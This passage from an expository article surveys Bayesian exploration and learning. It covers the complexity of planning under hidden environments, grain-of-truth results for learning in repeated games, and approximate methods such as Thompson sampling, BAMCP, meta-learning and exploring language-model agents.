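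Fijalkow and colleagues show that approximation is possible even when the hidden fact changes, as long as an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. A hidden fact that changes in a predictable way meets this condition, but the dealer's secret swaps do not.

The restriction to a fixed fact removes some of the obstacles but not others:

| Question | Hidden state can change unseen | Hidden fact is fixed, with a finite list of models |
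|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can the chance of eventual success get arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete, but fast for any fixed number of models |
| Approximating the best chance of eventual success | Impossible in general | Possible, but not always quickly unless P = NP |
| Is the best chance of eventual success above an exact threshold? | Undecidable | Open |

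The first row follows from the dinner game because the host's rule never changes. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that planning for a limited number of steps is also PSPACE-complete when the agent wants to do as well as possible in the worst environment on its list instead of on average. For the last row, Raskin (2026) reports in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* that nobody knows whether the exact question is decidable when the hidden fact is fixed.

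*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples for the question in the second row. In one, a card is missing from a standard deck, and the player can keep drawing and replacing cards before guessing which one is missing. After seeing all 51 remaining cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, the player knows the answer. In the other, the deck has an extra copy of one card. The player can get as close to certainty as they like by drawing for longer, but there is always some chance that another card has come up more often.

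In these card games, the player loses nothing by drawing again and so has no reason to stop exploring early. The results without a time limit therefore cover learning about a fixed fact, but not the trade-off between learning and immediate reward. The dinner game doesn't involve useful exploration either, because while it continues, the guest learns only that the choices so far haven't satisfied the host's rule, and can work out in advance which rules that would exclude.

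Exploration can be hard even when the models form a short list, the truth never changes, and each model predicts every result with certainty. Suppose a diner knows that exactly one of several ingredients makes them ill, and can learn more only by eating dishes from a fixed menu. With eight ingredients and an ideal menu, three dishes are enough, because each can halve the number of possible causes. But real dishes may divide the ingredients unevenly. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the series of tests that identifies the cause in the fewest steps on average is NP-hard.

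That certainty makes the problem easier than the dinner game. Bovy and colleagues note that planning for a limited number of steps is no harder than NP-complete when only the initial hidden state is random. With fifty models, results can split the list at most 49 times, so the whole plan is short enough to write down and check. In the dinner game, the coin can produce a million different sequences, and the guest may need a different response to each.

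### How few is few?

The results for a fixed number of models are of limited use for bandits. Raskin and Sankur point out that their agent has a complete description of each environment on its list, while a bandit player doesn't know the payoff rates. One can approximate a bandit problem by allowing only payoff rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but with ten restaurants, even this coarse grid gives 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, models.

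Bordais and Raskin prove that, even with only two environments and a known prior, no fast algorithm can approximate the best chance of success to arbitrary precision unless P = NP. Their proof relates this problem to finding the highest chance of success an agent can guarantee whichever environment it is in, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard. That guarantee equals an optimal agent's expected success under the least favourable prior over the two environments. A fast algorithm that worked for any given prior could therefore be used to find the guarantee by searching for the least favourable one.

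This result is about high precision, and a rough guarantee is easy to get. Suppose rewards are never negative and the agent can see everything except which model is true. For a limited number of steps, it can quickly find the best policy for each model separately. It can then multiply each policy's value under its own model by that model's prior weight, and follow the policy with the highest product. With *k* models, this gets at least 1/*k* of the best possible expected reward, or half with two models, because the optimal policy can't do better under any model than the best policy for that model. The agent never explores on purpose, which may be why it can fall short of the optimum.

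### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these results are about the worst case. If a class of problems is PSPACE-hard, any method that solves all of them exactly will probably be slow on some, but it may be fast on many others. Lusena and colleagues write about their own theorem that existing algorithms are often both fast and close to optimal, but that no one can guarantee this for every problem.

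Brice and colleagues' practical algorithm for several possible environments can take exponential time in the worst case, but on standard test problems it was much faster than the only earlier exact method. Planning can also take somewhat less computation when the hidden fact is fixed. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes: Efficient Analysis and Applications* (2020) speeds up planning with discounted rewards by using the fact that the agent is uncertain only about the environment, not about its current situation.

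Special structure can also lower the worst-case complexity. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent that sees either the complete current state or nothing at each step. Planning for a limited number of steps is then NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. Once the agent sees the state, its earlier history no longer matters, so it only has to plan from the last state it saw and the time since then.

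The theorems don't establish how often hard cases occur among the problems that people, animals or machines face. A large number of belief states doesn't prove that an agent can't plan exactly, because a shortcut may work for its problems. Anyone who claims it can't has to show that those problems include hard ones, and anyone who claims it can has to identify a shortcut that works for them.

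## When the unknown is another agent's strategy

A slot machine's payoff rate doesn't depend on what the gambler believes, but another player may be studying the gambler too and may change how they play in response. A player's strategy also contains far more to learn than a machine's payoff rate because, like any policy, it specifies what to do after every possible history. If two players each choose between two actions every round, a strategy for three rounds must cover 21 histories (1 before the first round, 4 before the second and 16 before the third). Each player therefore has 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic strategies. For ten rounds, the number of strategies has more than 100,000 digits.

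Experimenting on another player can also reduce the payoff in every later round, whereas a gambler who pulls a bad arm once loses only that pull. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game repeats forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. One player thinks that the other either always cooperates or cooperates only until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth 30 either way. Defecting forever is worth 50 against the unconditional cooperator, but only 14 against the one who retaliates. The player should therefore test the other by defecting only if the probability of unconditional cooperation is above 4/9.

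### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can learn to predict each other's play. In their theorem, each player knows their own payoffs, starts with private beliefs about the other's strategy, and chooses a strategy that maximises expected discounted reward given those beliefs. The beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. They concluded that the players will eventually predict the future play of the game accurately, which means getting the probabilities right if the opponent randomises. The players will also eventually play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others.

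The prediction half uses the same inequality that limits the loss of a forecaster who uses the universal mixture. If a player gives the opponent's true strategy a prior weight of 10%, their total log loss is at most about 3.3 bits higher than that of someone who knew the strategy, however long the game lasts.

The theorem covers what happens in the game, but not what would have happened if someone had played differently. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate. Each is 90% sure the other would retaliate forever after a defection, and assigns the remaining 10% to the truth, which is that the other would cooperate unconditionally. Defecting to test the other player has an expected payoff of only 17.6, compared with 30 for cooperating, so neither ever does it. They predict every round correctly and behave exactly like two players in an equilibrium who really would retaliate,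 but both stay 90% sure of something false about how the other would respond to a defection.

### Matching pennies with private tastes

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* describes a simple game in which rational players almost never meet the grain-of-truth requirement, even though any positive probability would satisfy it.

The game is a version of matching pennies. Every day, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize; otherwise, A buys B one. When the prize is always a dollar and both players care only about money, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads half the time. Each player can work this out and so predict the other's probabilities.

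Foster and Young then replace the dollar with four different prizes. A gets an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. B gets a coke if A shows heads and B tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes the prizes.

Suppose first that the players care only about the current day, and that B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending with heads. A might predict tails and so play tails for certain. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The two players' firm predictions can't both be right, so if both are to predict well, at least one of them must randomise.

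A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected value. Suppose that B, having seen those ten days, thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is choosing between getting a coke and buying a cone if A plays heads, and between getting chips and buying a shake if A plays tails. B is indifferent only if the difference between the chips and the shake matters to B exactly 0.127/0.873 (about 0.145) times as much as the difference between the coke and the cone. If B's tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they have exactly this ratio is zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, so B can hold only finitely many predictions, and the probability that B's tastes make B indifferent under any of them is still zero.

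Knowing how tastes vary in the population doesn't help. Suppose A correctly works out that 60% of the people who could have played as B has so far would now choose heads. That figure is right for the group but badly wrong for each member, whose probability of choosing heads is either 1 or 0.

The general theorem allows the players to care about the future. It makes these assumptions:

- The game is a small variation on a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability.
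- Chance varies each payoff independently and continuously within a narrow range, once, before play begins. Both players know how the variations are distributed, but each sees only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, with any discount factors below 1.
- They predict each other by any method that uses only the actions they have seen.

If the range is narrow enough, then for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Learning here only requires the average squared error in a player's predictions to approach zero over time, so occasional mistakes don't count as failure.

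Patient players could coordinate on long patterns, so the proof needs an extra step. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is nearly the other's loss. If both predicted well, neither could expect to win much more than zero, so neither could ever make a nearly certain move, because the other would predict and exploit it. Both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. But a player who does that must be indifferent between playing heads in all those rounds and playing tails in all of them, and this indifference again has probability zero.

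Kalai and Lehrer proved that players whose beliefs both contain a grain of truth learn to predict each other. For almost all tastes, the players can't both learn to do this, so no choice of priors can give both of them a grain of truth. This result doesn't establish that the players lose much reward. Foster and Young point out that the average behaviour of players who can't predict each other may still look like an equilibrium to an observer.

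### Best responses that the beliefs leave out

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that predicting and optimising can conflict even when every player knows all the payoffs.

His main example is ordinary matching pennies, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. If the opponent really uses one of these three strategies, the player will learn to predict them. But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs. The player who wants to match should use a fourth strategy, which is to watch the opponent's first move and switch to it if necessary. For the same reason, the opponent should also use a strategy outside the three.

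Suppose each player starts with equal weights on the three strategies and both begin with heads. After the first round, the matcher gives "always heads" a weight of 2/3 and decides to keep playing heads. The opponent reasons the same way and decides to play tails from then on. In the second round, the matcher sees tails after heads, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. Against a fair coin, every action has the same value, so the matcher has no reason to stop playing heads. The matcher can lose every later round while remaining certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin.

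Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then changes again. Nachbar proves this for any neutral list, his term for one that doesn't build in a particular outcome. A neutral list meets five conditions. It doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats both players and all labels for actions alike. If it includes a strategy, it also includes trivial variants, such as one that plays tails whenever the first would play heads. It doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions. For every randomising strategy, it includes at least one deterministic strategy that only chooses actions the randomising one might choose.

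The theorem applies to games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. In these games, if the players are impatient enough and a player's beliefs let that player learn to predict every strategy on a neutral list, no strategy on the list is a best response to those beliefs. In many games, including matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, this is true however patient the players are.

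The proof for matching pennies starts with any deterministic strategy on the matcher's list. The opponent's list must contain a strategy that works out the matcher's next move and does the opposite, since this is a trivial variant of the matcher's own strategy. The matcher would lose every round against it. If the matcher could learn to predict this opponent, they would see the loss coming and change their move, so the original strategy can't have been a best response. A randomising strategy can't be one either. If it were, every deterministic strategy it might produce would also be a best response, but at least one of those is on the list and so already ruled out.

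So a player can't safely assume that any strategy that is rational for them is also possible for their opponent. Nachbar illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which two players do well if they choose different actions and badly if they choose the same one. Two copies of a deterministic strategy always choose the same action. A player who could learn to predict a copy of themselves would therefore want to deviate, and would no longer be playing that strategy.

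Nachbar stresses that his theorem doesn't make failure inevitable or even likely. Players may happen to start with beliefs that fit each other. But then they are already partly coordinated before they learn anything, and learning was supposed to produce that coordination.

Beliefs that leave out the best response can still produce reasonable behaviour. In fictitious play, each player treats the other as a biased coin and responds to the estimated bias. In matching pennies, both players come to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, though typically neither is randomizing, and the long-run frequencies of their actions match the equilibrium. In some games with more actions, however, their play cycles in a pattern that is obvious to an outsider but that neither player ever detects.

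Computability becomes a problem again if a player gives positive weight to every strategy that a program can carry out. Nachbar's theorem implies that no program can then carry out the best response. This remains true even if the response only has to be within a small fixed margin of optimal after every history. A program can respond almost optimally to beliefs that it can compute, but it can't compute these beliefs, because no algorithm can list all the programs that always answer and no others.

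### Known opponents with no computable best response

If a player knows exactly which program the opponent is running, they have nothing left to learn. That knowledge is enough to choose a move in matching pennies, because the player can run the same program and see the opponent's next move, but it may not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that when players care about their long-run average payoff, some programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a best response that no program can carry out. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a similar result for a large class of games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable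 Strategies*, determined exactly which games have this property when players care about long-run average payoffs.

The constructions make the opponent set a series of tests that no program can pass. A version for the prisoner's dilemma works as follows, using the payoffs above:

1. The opponent has a numbered list of all programs. Every second round is a test, and test *t* is about what program *t* does when given the number *t* as input.
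2. The player answers through their move. If the program outputs 0, the right answer is to cooperate. If it outputs anything else, the right answer is to defect. If it never stops, either move is acceptable.
3. The opponent cooperates in every round while running the programs in the background, a few more steps at a time. If it ever discovers that an earlier answer was wrong, it defects forever.

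The opponent needs only finite computation in each round, so its strategy is computable. The best response is to cooperate in the tests that require it and defect in all other rounds. This averages at least 4 per round, because the player gets at least 3 in each test and 5 in each round between tests. A player who gives a wrong answer is eventually caught and averages at most 1 in the long run.

Suppose a program *A* passed every test. Then there is a program *B* that takes a number *t*, works out how *A* would answer test *t*, and outputs 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". *B* is also on the list, say as number *k*. If *B* outputs 0 when given *k*, the right answer to test *k* is to cooperate, so *A* cooperates and *B* should have output 1. If *B* outputs 1, the right answer is to defect, so *A* defects and *B* should have output 0. Both cases are contradictions, so no program can pass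 every test, and every program ends up with an average of at most 1.

Dargaj and Simonsen show that such an opponent's strategy, though it seems contrived, can be part of a Nash equilibrium, so the opponent need not lose anything by playing it. They place the tests at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes them too rare to affect either player's average payoff. For average payoffs, they prove that an opponent can have a computable strategy that has a best response but no computable best response if and only if some action of the opponent's keeps the player below the game's highest payoff. Defection does this in the prisoner's dilemma, but no action does it in rock–paper–scissors, because every move can be beaten.

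Discounting reduces the damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, a program that stored the right answers to the first 50 tests in a table could not fail a test before round 100, and the rounds after that carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. Such a table always exists because it is finite, but no general method can fill it in. The theorems also don't show that opponents like this are common. Against an opponent with a fixed, finite memory, some strategy that also has a fixed, finite memory is a best response, and Zame and Nachbar note that a program can always find it. That search may run into the computational demands of planning described in the previous section.

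### Learning only what optimal players would do

One way to preserve Kalai and Lehrer's result is to ask players to learn less. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks too much in requiring that players be able to predict every strategy on the list, because they only need to predict the play that results when both optimise.

Suppose the newcomer and a friend each choose between two restaurants every evening without talking to each other, and both get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent who always does what is worst for the player. Here, that friend would always go to the other restaurant and so also eat alone every night. Norman calls such a player an "evil twin" who is "evil not only to his twin, but also to himself". A friend who wanted to meet and could predict the newcomer would never behave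 this way, so the newcomer doesn't need to be able to learn this strategy. In matching pennies, by contrast, an opponent who always mismatches wins every round, so the player can't dismiss the possibility of facing one.

Norman proves that play eventually approximates an equilibrium if the players' strategies stay close to optimal given their beliefs and the players can learn to predict the play that those strategies produce. For games like the restaurant problem, he shows that very simple beliefs can be enough. Each player knows a limit on how many past rounds the other's strategy can depend on, and spreads their prior evenly over all strategies within that limit. In the proof, the players randomise until they happen to coordinate, and then stay coordinated. If the two friends each toss a fair coin every evening, the chance that they still haven't met after ten evenings is less than one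 in a thousand.

The players need to know the memory limit in advance, and the proof fails if they know only that some limit exists. Norman's approach also does not resolve the conflict for matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, at least when the players are impatient. If every nearly optimal strategy on the list gives every action positive probability after every history, the conflict remains however patient the players are.

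Another option for these games is to relax strict rationality and let players maximise expected utility only approximately. Norman reports a 2015 result by Yuichi Noguchi in which such players approach equilibrium if their priors are carefully chosen and their behaviour changes smoothly with their beliefs. They can randomise when two actions are almost equally good, so they do not need the exact indifference in Foster and Young's argument.

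### Agents that can include each other

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein kept exact optimisation and looked for a class of strategies wide enough to contain its own best responses. Their 2016 paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. One can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number *p*. It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

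The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or a definite no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which the oracle's rules allow. Players in ordinary matching pennies avoid contradiction in the same way, by tossing fair coins.

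The class of strategies that programs can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for suitable priors over the class. An agent like AIXI can therefore give positive probability to an opponent like itself, which the ordinary universal mixture doesn't allow. Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the class isn't neutral. It contains strategies that randomise but lacks the deterministic versions his proof requires. Foster and Young's theorem still applies, because the class is countable. It can cover only countably many possible tastes, and tastes drawn from a continuous range have probability zero of being among them.

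A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good exploration. In an unknown environment, a Bayes-optimal agent with such an oracle can still have a dogmatic prior and stop learning too early. The 2016 paper shows that agents using Thompson sampling, by contrast, converge to playing approximate equilibria in any unknown computable environment they share.

No program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program's answers can eventually settle on the oracle's. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends this work. If the players know the rules and payoffs of a repeated game, ordinary Bayes-optimal players with these beliefs converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. If they don't, the guarantee again relies on Thompson sampling. Many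 reflective oracles exist, and the players must all use the same one, so they share a way of settling exact ties before the game begins.

Meulemans and colleagues (2025) describe an embedded agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, using a prior over whole universes that contain it. Because the agent is uncertain about how it will act, it can learn that another player runs a similar algorithm and use its own behaviour as evidence about the other player's.

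This can change what counts as a best response. Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. One agent gives probability *q* to the other making the same choice, and otherwise expects the other to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate if *q* is above 1/3. In standard game theory, defecting is always better, because a player's choice has no effect on the other's. Agents that reason this way can reach forms of cooperation that aren't Nash equilibria. But suitable beliefs can make any deterministic policy a best response for such an agent, so its behaviour depends heavily on what it initially believes about itself.

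### Beliefs that describe only part of an opponent

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the opponent completely. It is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. For example, the hypothesis "the opponent plays heads in every even round" doesn't constrain the odd rounds. A matcher who accepts this hypothesis can play heads in even rounds and toss a fair coin in odd ones, which guarantees an average of 0.5 per round. The guarantee holds even if the opponent's true strategy is uncomputable or more complicated than the matcher, as long as the opponent does play heads in every even round.

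The guarantee covers only regularities that the agent has a hypothesis for. If the opponent also plays tails in every odd round, the matcher could win every time, but an agent without a hypothesis about odd rounds may never exploit this.

Planning for the worst case can also suppress exploration. In the earlier problem, the agent has two pulls and a safe arm that always gives 0.55. Suppose its only hypothesis is that the unknown arm can give any reward between 0 and 1 on each pull. Trying the unknown arm first then guarantees only 0.55, from the safe pull that remains. Playing safe twice gives 1.10, so the agent never tries the unknown arm. A second hypothesis, that the unknown arm always gives at least 0.9, can change this. The agent can try the arm, stay with it if the first reward is at least 0.9, and otherwise switch to the safe arm. This plan guarantees 1.8 under the second hypothesis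 but still only 0.55 under the first. If the agent weights the two guarantees by its prior, it should explore only when the second hypothesis has a weight above 0.44.

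## Approximating the Bayesian ideal

An agent that can't follow the Bayes-optimal policy exactly can keep its prior and approximate the policy. It can act on one model drawn from its posterior, search a sample of possible futures, or train in advance on many problems drawn from its prior.

### Acting on one model at a time

William Thompson proposed the simplest of these methods in 1933. Thompson sampling repeats three steps:

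1. Draw one model at random from the posterior, so that a model with twice the weight is twice as likely to come up.
2. Take the action that would be best if that model were true.
3. Update the posterior on the result by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the newcomer chooses between two untried restaurants, A and B, with a flat prior over each success rate. In the first round, the newcomer draws a rate of 0.62 for A and 0.35 for B, goes to A and has a bad meal, which makes low draws for A more likely. In the second round, the newcomer draws 0.28 for A and 0.51 for B, goes to B and has a good meal, which makes high draws for B more likely. The chance of choosing B rises from 1/2 in the first round to 2/3 in the second and 5/6 in the third.

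Those figures are also the agent's probabilities that B is the better restaurant. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that the agent assigns to it being the best, so exploration fades as evidence builds up but doesn't stop while any doubt remains. In the earlier example with a safe arm at 0.55, the Bayes-optimal agent abandoned the unknown arm for good after one failure, but Thompson sampling would still have a 20% chance of trying it again in each round. Because it keeps exploring, Thompson sampling has the long-run guarantee that AIXI lacks.

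Thompson sampling takes little computation because the agent solves only one model at a time, as if it were certain of it, and never considers how its beliefs might change. For the same reason, it never acts in order to learn. In the earlier example with one good restaurant out of ten, the newcomer did best to read the reviews first. But under each model, the best action is to go straight to the restaurant that is good in that model, so an agent using Thompson sampling tries the restaurants one by one without ever reading the reviews. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a mail robot that tries office after office and never checks the building's directory.

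Drawing a new model at every step can also make an agent dither. *Better Optimism By Bayes* describes a corridor with a reward at one end. The agent starts in the middle and thinks the reward is equally likely to be at either end, so each new draw sends it left or right at random. If the ends are 10 steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach one, while a Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and gets there in 10. Keeping the same model for a whole episode, as in posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, avoids this dithering. The agent still won't take an action that is useful only for the information it provides, such as reading reviews.

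### Searching a tree of possible beliefs

An agent can plan to learn without working through every possible future. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced a method for this called Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP. Before each real action, it builds a tree of possible histories by running many simulations:

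1. Draw one model from the current posterior and use it for the whole simulation.
2. At each point in the tree, choose the action with the highest score. The score is the action's average simulated reward so far plus a bonus, *c*√(log *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of earlier simulations that reached this point, *n* is the number that took this action, and *c* is a constant. The drawn model then generates the result.
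3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it, and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. Use the simulation's rewards to update the average for every action along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return, ignoring the bonus. BAMCP therefore does use a separate rule for exploring, but only in simulation, where a bad choice uses computing time and loses no reward.

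Like Thompson sampling, BAMCP draws models from the posterior, but its choices within a simulation depend on the simulated history, not on which model it drew. A simulated newcomer has to read the reviews to know which restaurant is good, so reading them gets a high average return across simulations.

BAMCP also avoids applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose an arm's success rate is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and 1,000 simulations start by pulling it. About 500 simulations use each rate. The pull succeeds in about 400 of those using 0.8 and 100 of those using 0.2, so 80% of the simulations that continue from a success use the higher rate, which matches the result from Bayes' rule. For *K* simulations of *T* steps each, BAMCP needs about *K* draws from the posterior and one belief update. Updating at every simulated step would take about *K* × *T* draws.

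Guez and colleagues prove that the estimated value converges on the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows, apart from a small error from cutting each simulation short. They give no guarantee for any finite number of simulations. If the best plan lies in a part of the tree that looks poor at first, the search can go a very long time without exploring it. Suppose the only reward comes after twenty left-or-right choices in exactly the right order. About one in a million random simulations will find it, and each additional choice halves that probability.

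The Gittins index gives an exact answer for checking approximations. Suppose the safe payoff is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95. An arm with a flat prior, 16 successes and 18 failures has an index of 0.5044, so the agent should pull it rather than take the safe payoff. Guez and colleagues found that BAMCP converged slowly when the options were this close in value. Slow convergence does little harm here, because one wrong choice loses less than 0.005 out of a total payoff of about 10.

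In 2012, BAMCP had the best results on four standard test problems. The largest was a maze with 264 states, in which the agent collected flags for 20,000 steps and had up to 1.5 seconds to plan each step. BAMCP earned an average of 965. A method that optimistically combined several posterior samples earned 671, and one that added a bonus for rarely tried actions earned 185. On a problem with nine states, planning ahead made little difference. BAMCP earned 388, the bonus method 386 and a form of Thompson sampling 377.

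*Better Optimism By Bayes* compares BAMCP with Thompson sampling on real records of 8,124 mushrooms. The agent sees one mushroom at a time, described by 22 attributes, and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring one earns nothing. Eating is worthwhile only if the mushroom is more than 75% likely to be edible. Since about 52% are edible, an agent that ate everything would lose an average of 4.6 per mushroom. BAMCP earned a positive total reward even when it started with no examples, although its prior was only a rough guess at how mushroom attributes go together. Thompson sampling used the same prior and did worse, probably because it is too optimistic. It eats a mushroom whenever the expected reward is positive under the one model it has sampled, even if the average over all models is strongly negative.

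The two agents began with identical beliefs and updated them by the same rule, but one ate mushrooms that the other would have left alone. Predicting how an approximately Bayesian agent will explore therefore requires knowing both its prior and which approximation it uses.

### Paying the cost in training

An agent can also do most of the calculation before it meets its problem. The designer draws a task from the prior, lets a neural network with a memory act in it, adjusts the network slightly to increase its reward, and repeats this with many new tasks. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The network receives only its own past actions and their results, so it has to identify the task it is in to do well.

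The network's average reward over these tasks estimates V(π), the score that the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes. A network that reached the highest possible average would therefore be Bayes-optimal for that prior, even though nobody had programmed it to use Bayes' rule or rewarded it for exploring. Training may take a long time, but each decision afterwards is quick.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training gets this far in practice. They trained networks on two-armed bandits with payoffs drawn from a known prior, in episodes of 20 pulls, and compared their rewards with those of an agent that followed the Gittins index. Over 500 episodes and 10 separate training runs, the two were almost indistinguishable. (The index is strictly optimal only for an endless future, so the yardstick may be slightly off for 20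 pulls.)

The researchers also examined the networks' memories and could translate them into the counts of successes and failures that a Bayes-optimal agent keeps, accurately enough to reproduce the networks' behaviour. Translating the counts into the networks' memories worked less well. The researchers suspect that the networks also stored details that a Bayes-optimal agent would discard, such as the order of the results.

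This is good evidence that training can produce Bayes-optimal exploration, but only for small problems. The comparison requires an exact solution, and the approximation is unnecessary when one is available. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks, training may not converge or the network may be unable to represent the best policy.

The training tasks play the role of the prior, and poorly chosen tasks carry the same risks as a bad prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain things were. For example, a network trained only on restaurants with fixed success rates is not trained to treat a run of bad meals as a sign of a new chef.

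### Language-model agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, applied Bayes-adaptive training to language models that solve maths problems. For each training problem, the language model wrote five attempted solutions. Each answer it reached, along with the correct one, became a hypothesis about what the answer was. The training method then valued each step of a solution under every hypothesis and averaged the values with these weights:

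weight ∝ language model's probability for the answer × e^(−β × total error in predicting rewards)

The constant β controls how quickly a hypothesis loses weight when its predictions fail. The aim was to teach the language model when to abandon one line of reasoning and try another.

In a toy task, an agent gets a reward for producing a given digit three times in a row. The digit is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. A conventionally trained agent memorised 000 and 111 and failed the test, while the Bayes-adaptive agent learned to move on to sequences it hadn't tried.

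The gains on real maths problems were small. Averaged over four problem sets, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60.3%, compared with 58.4% after a standard form of training. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.3%, compared with 58.9%. The token savings were larger, and the models needed up to 50% fewer tokens to reach an answer.

In theory, an adaptive policy can do much better than one that can't react to feedback. If four answers are equally likely and the agent can check them one after another, the adaptive policy always succeeds, while the other succeeds a quarter of the time. But in the maths tests, the language model gets no reward signal while it works. It has to infer whether an attempt has failed, so it can't eliminate answers as reliably as the theory assumes.

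Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents real feedback in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their training method, LaMer, lets a 4-billion-parameter language model attempt the same task up to three times. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with the note and the earlier attempt available. Rewards from later attempts also count towards the score of earlier ones, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt in between, so a failed attempt can be worthwhile if it reveals something useful. The table compares LaMer's success rates with those of the best standard training method.

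| Task | Standard, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Standard, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper, which has hidden mines, and Webshop, a simulated online shop, LaMer's agents did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. This is expected of agents that give up some immediate reward for information. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the player can see the whole board from the start. The improvement there probably comes from correcting planning mistakes, so not all of LaMer's gains are due to exploration.

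LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts must run in sequence. Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with other ways of training and prompting language models, but not with a Bayes-optimal policy, so it is unclear how close to optimal its exploration was.

Liu and colleagues recommend using established algorithms as templates for language agents. Their template for exploration is a form of posterior sampling that Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built from three language models in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*. One writes a specific guess about how the environment works, another acts as if the guess were true, and the third updates a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know. The method doesn't require telling the language models to explore, and because the summary stands in for the posterior, it can handle problems that are hard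 to express in standard probability distributions.

Like any Bayesian agent, this one depends on having the truth in its prior. In a customer-service task, a language model listed the possible causes of a customer's problem and sometimes left out the real one. When the experimenters made sure the real cause was on the list, the agent did far better than rival designs.

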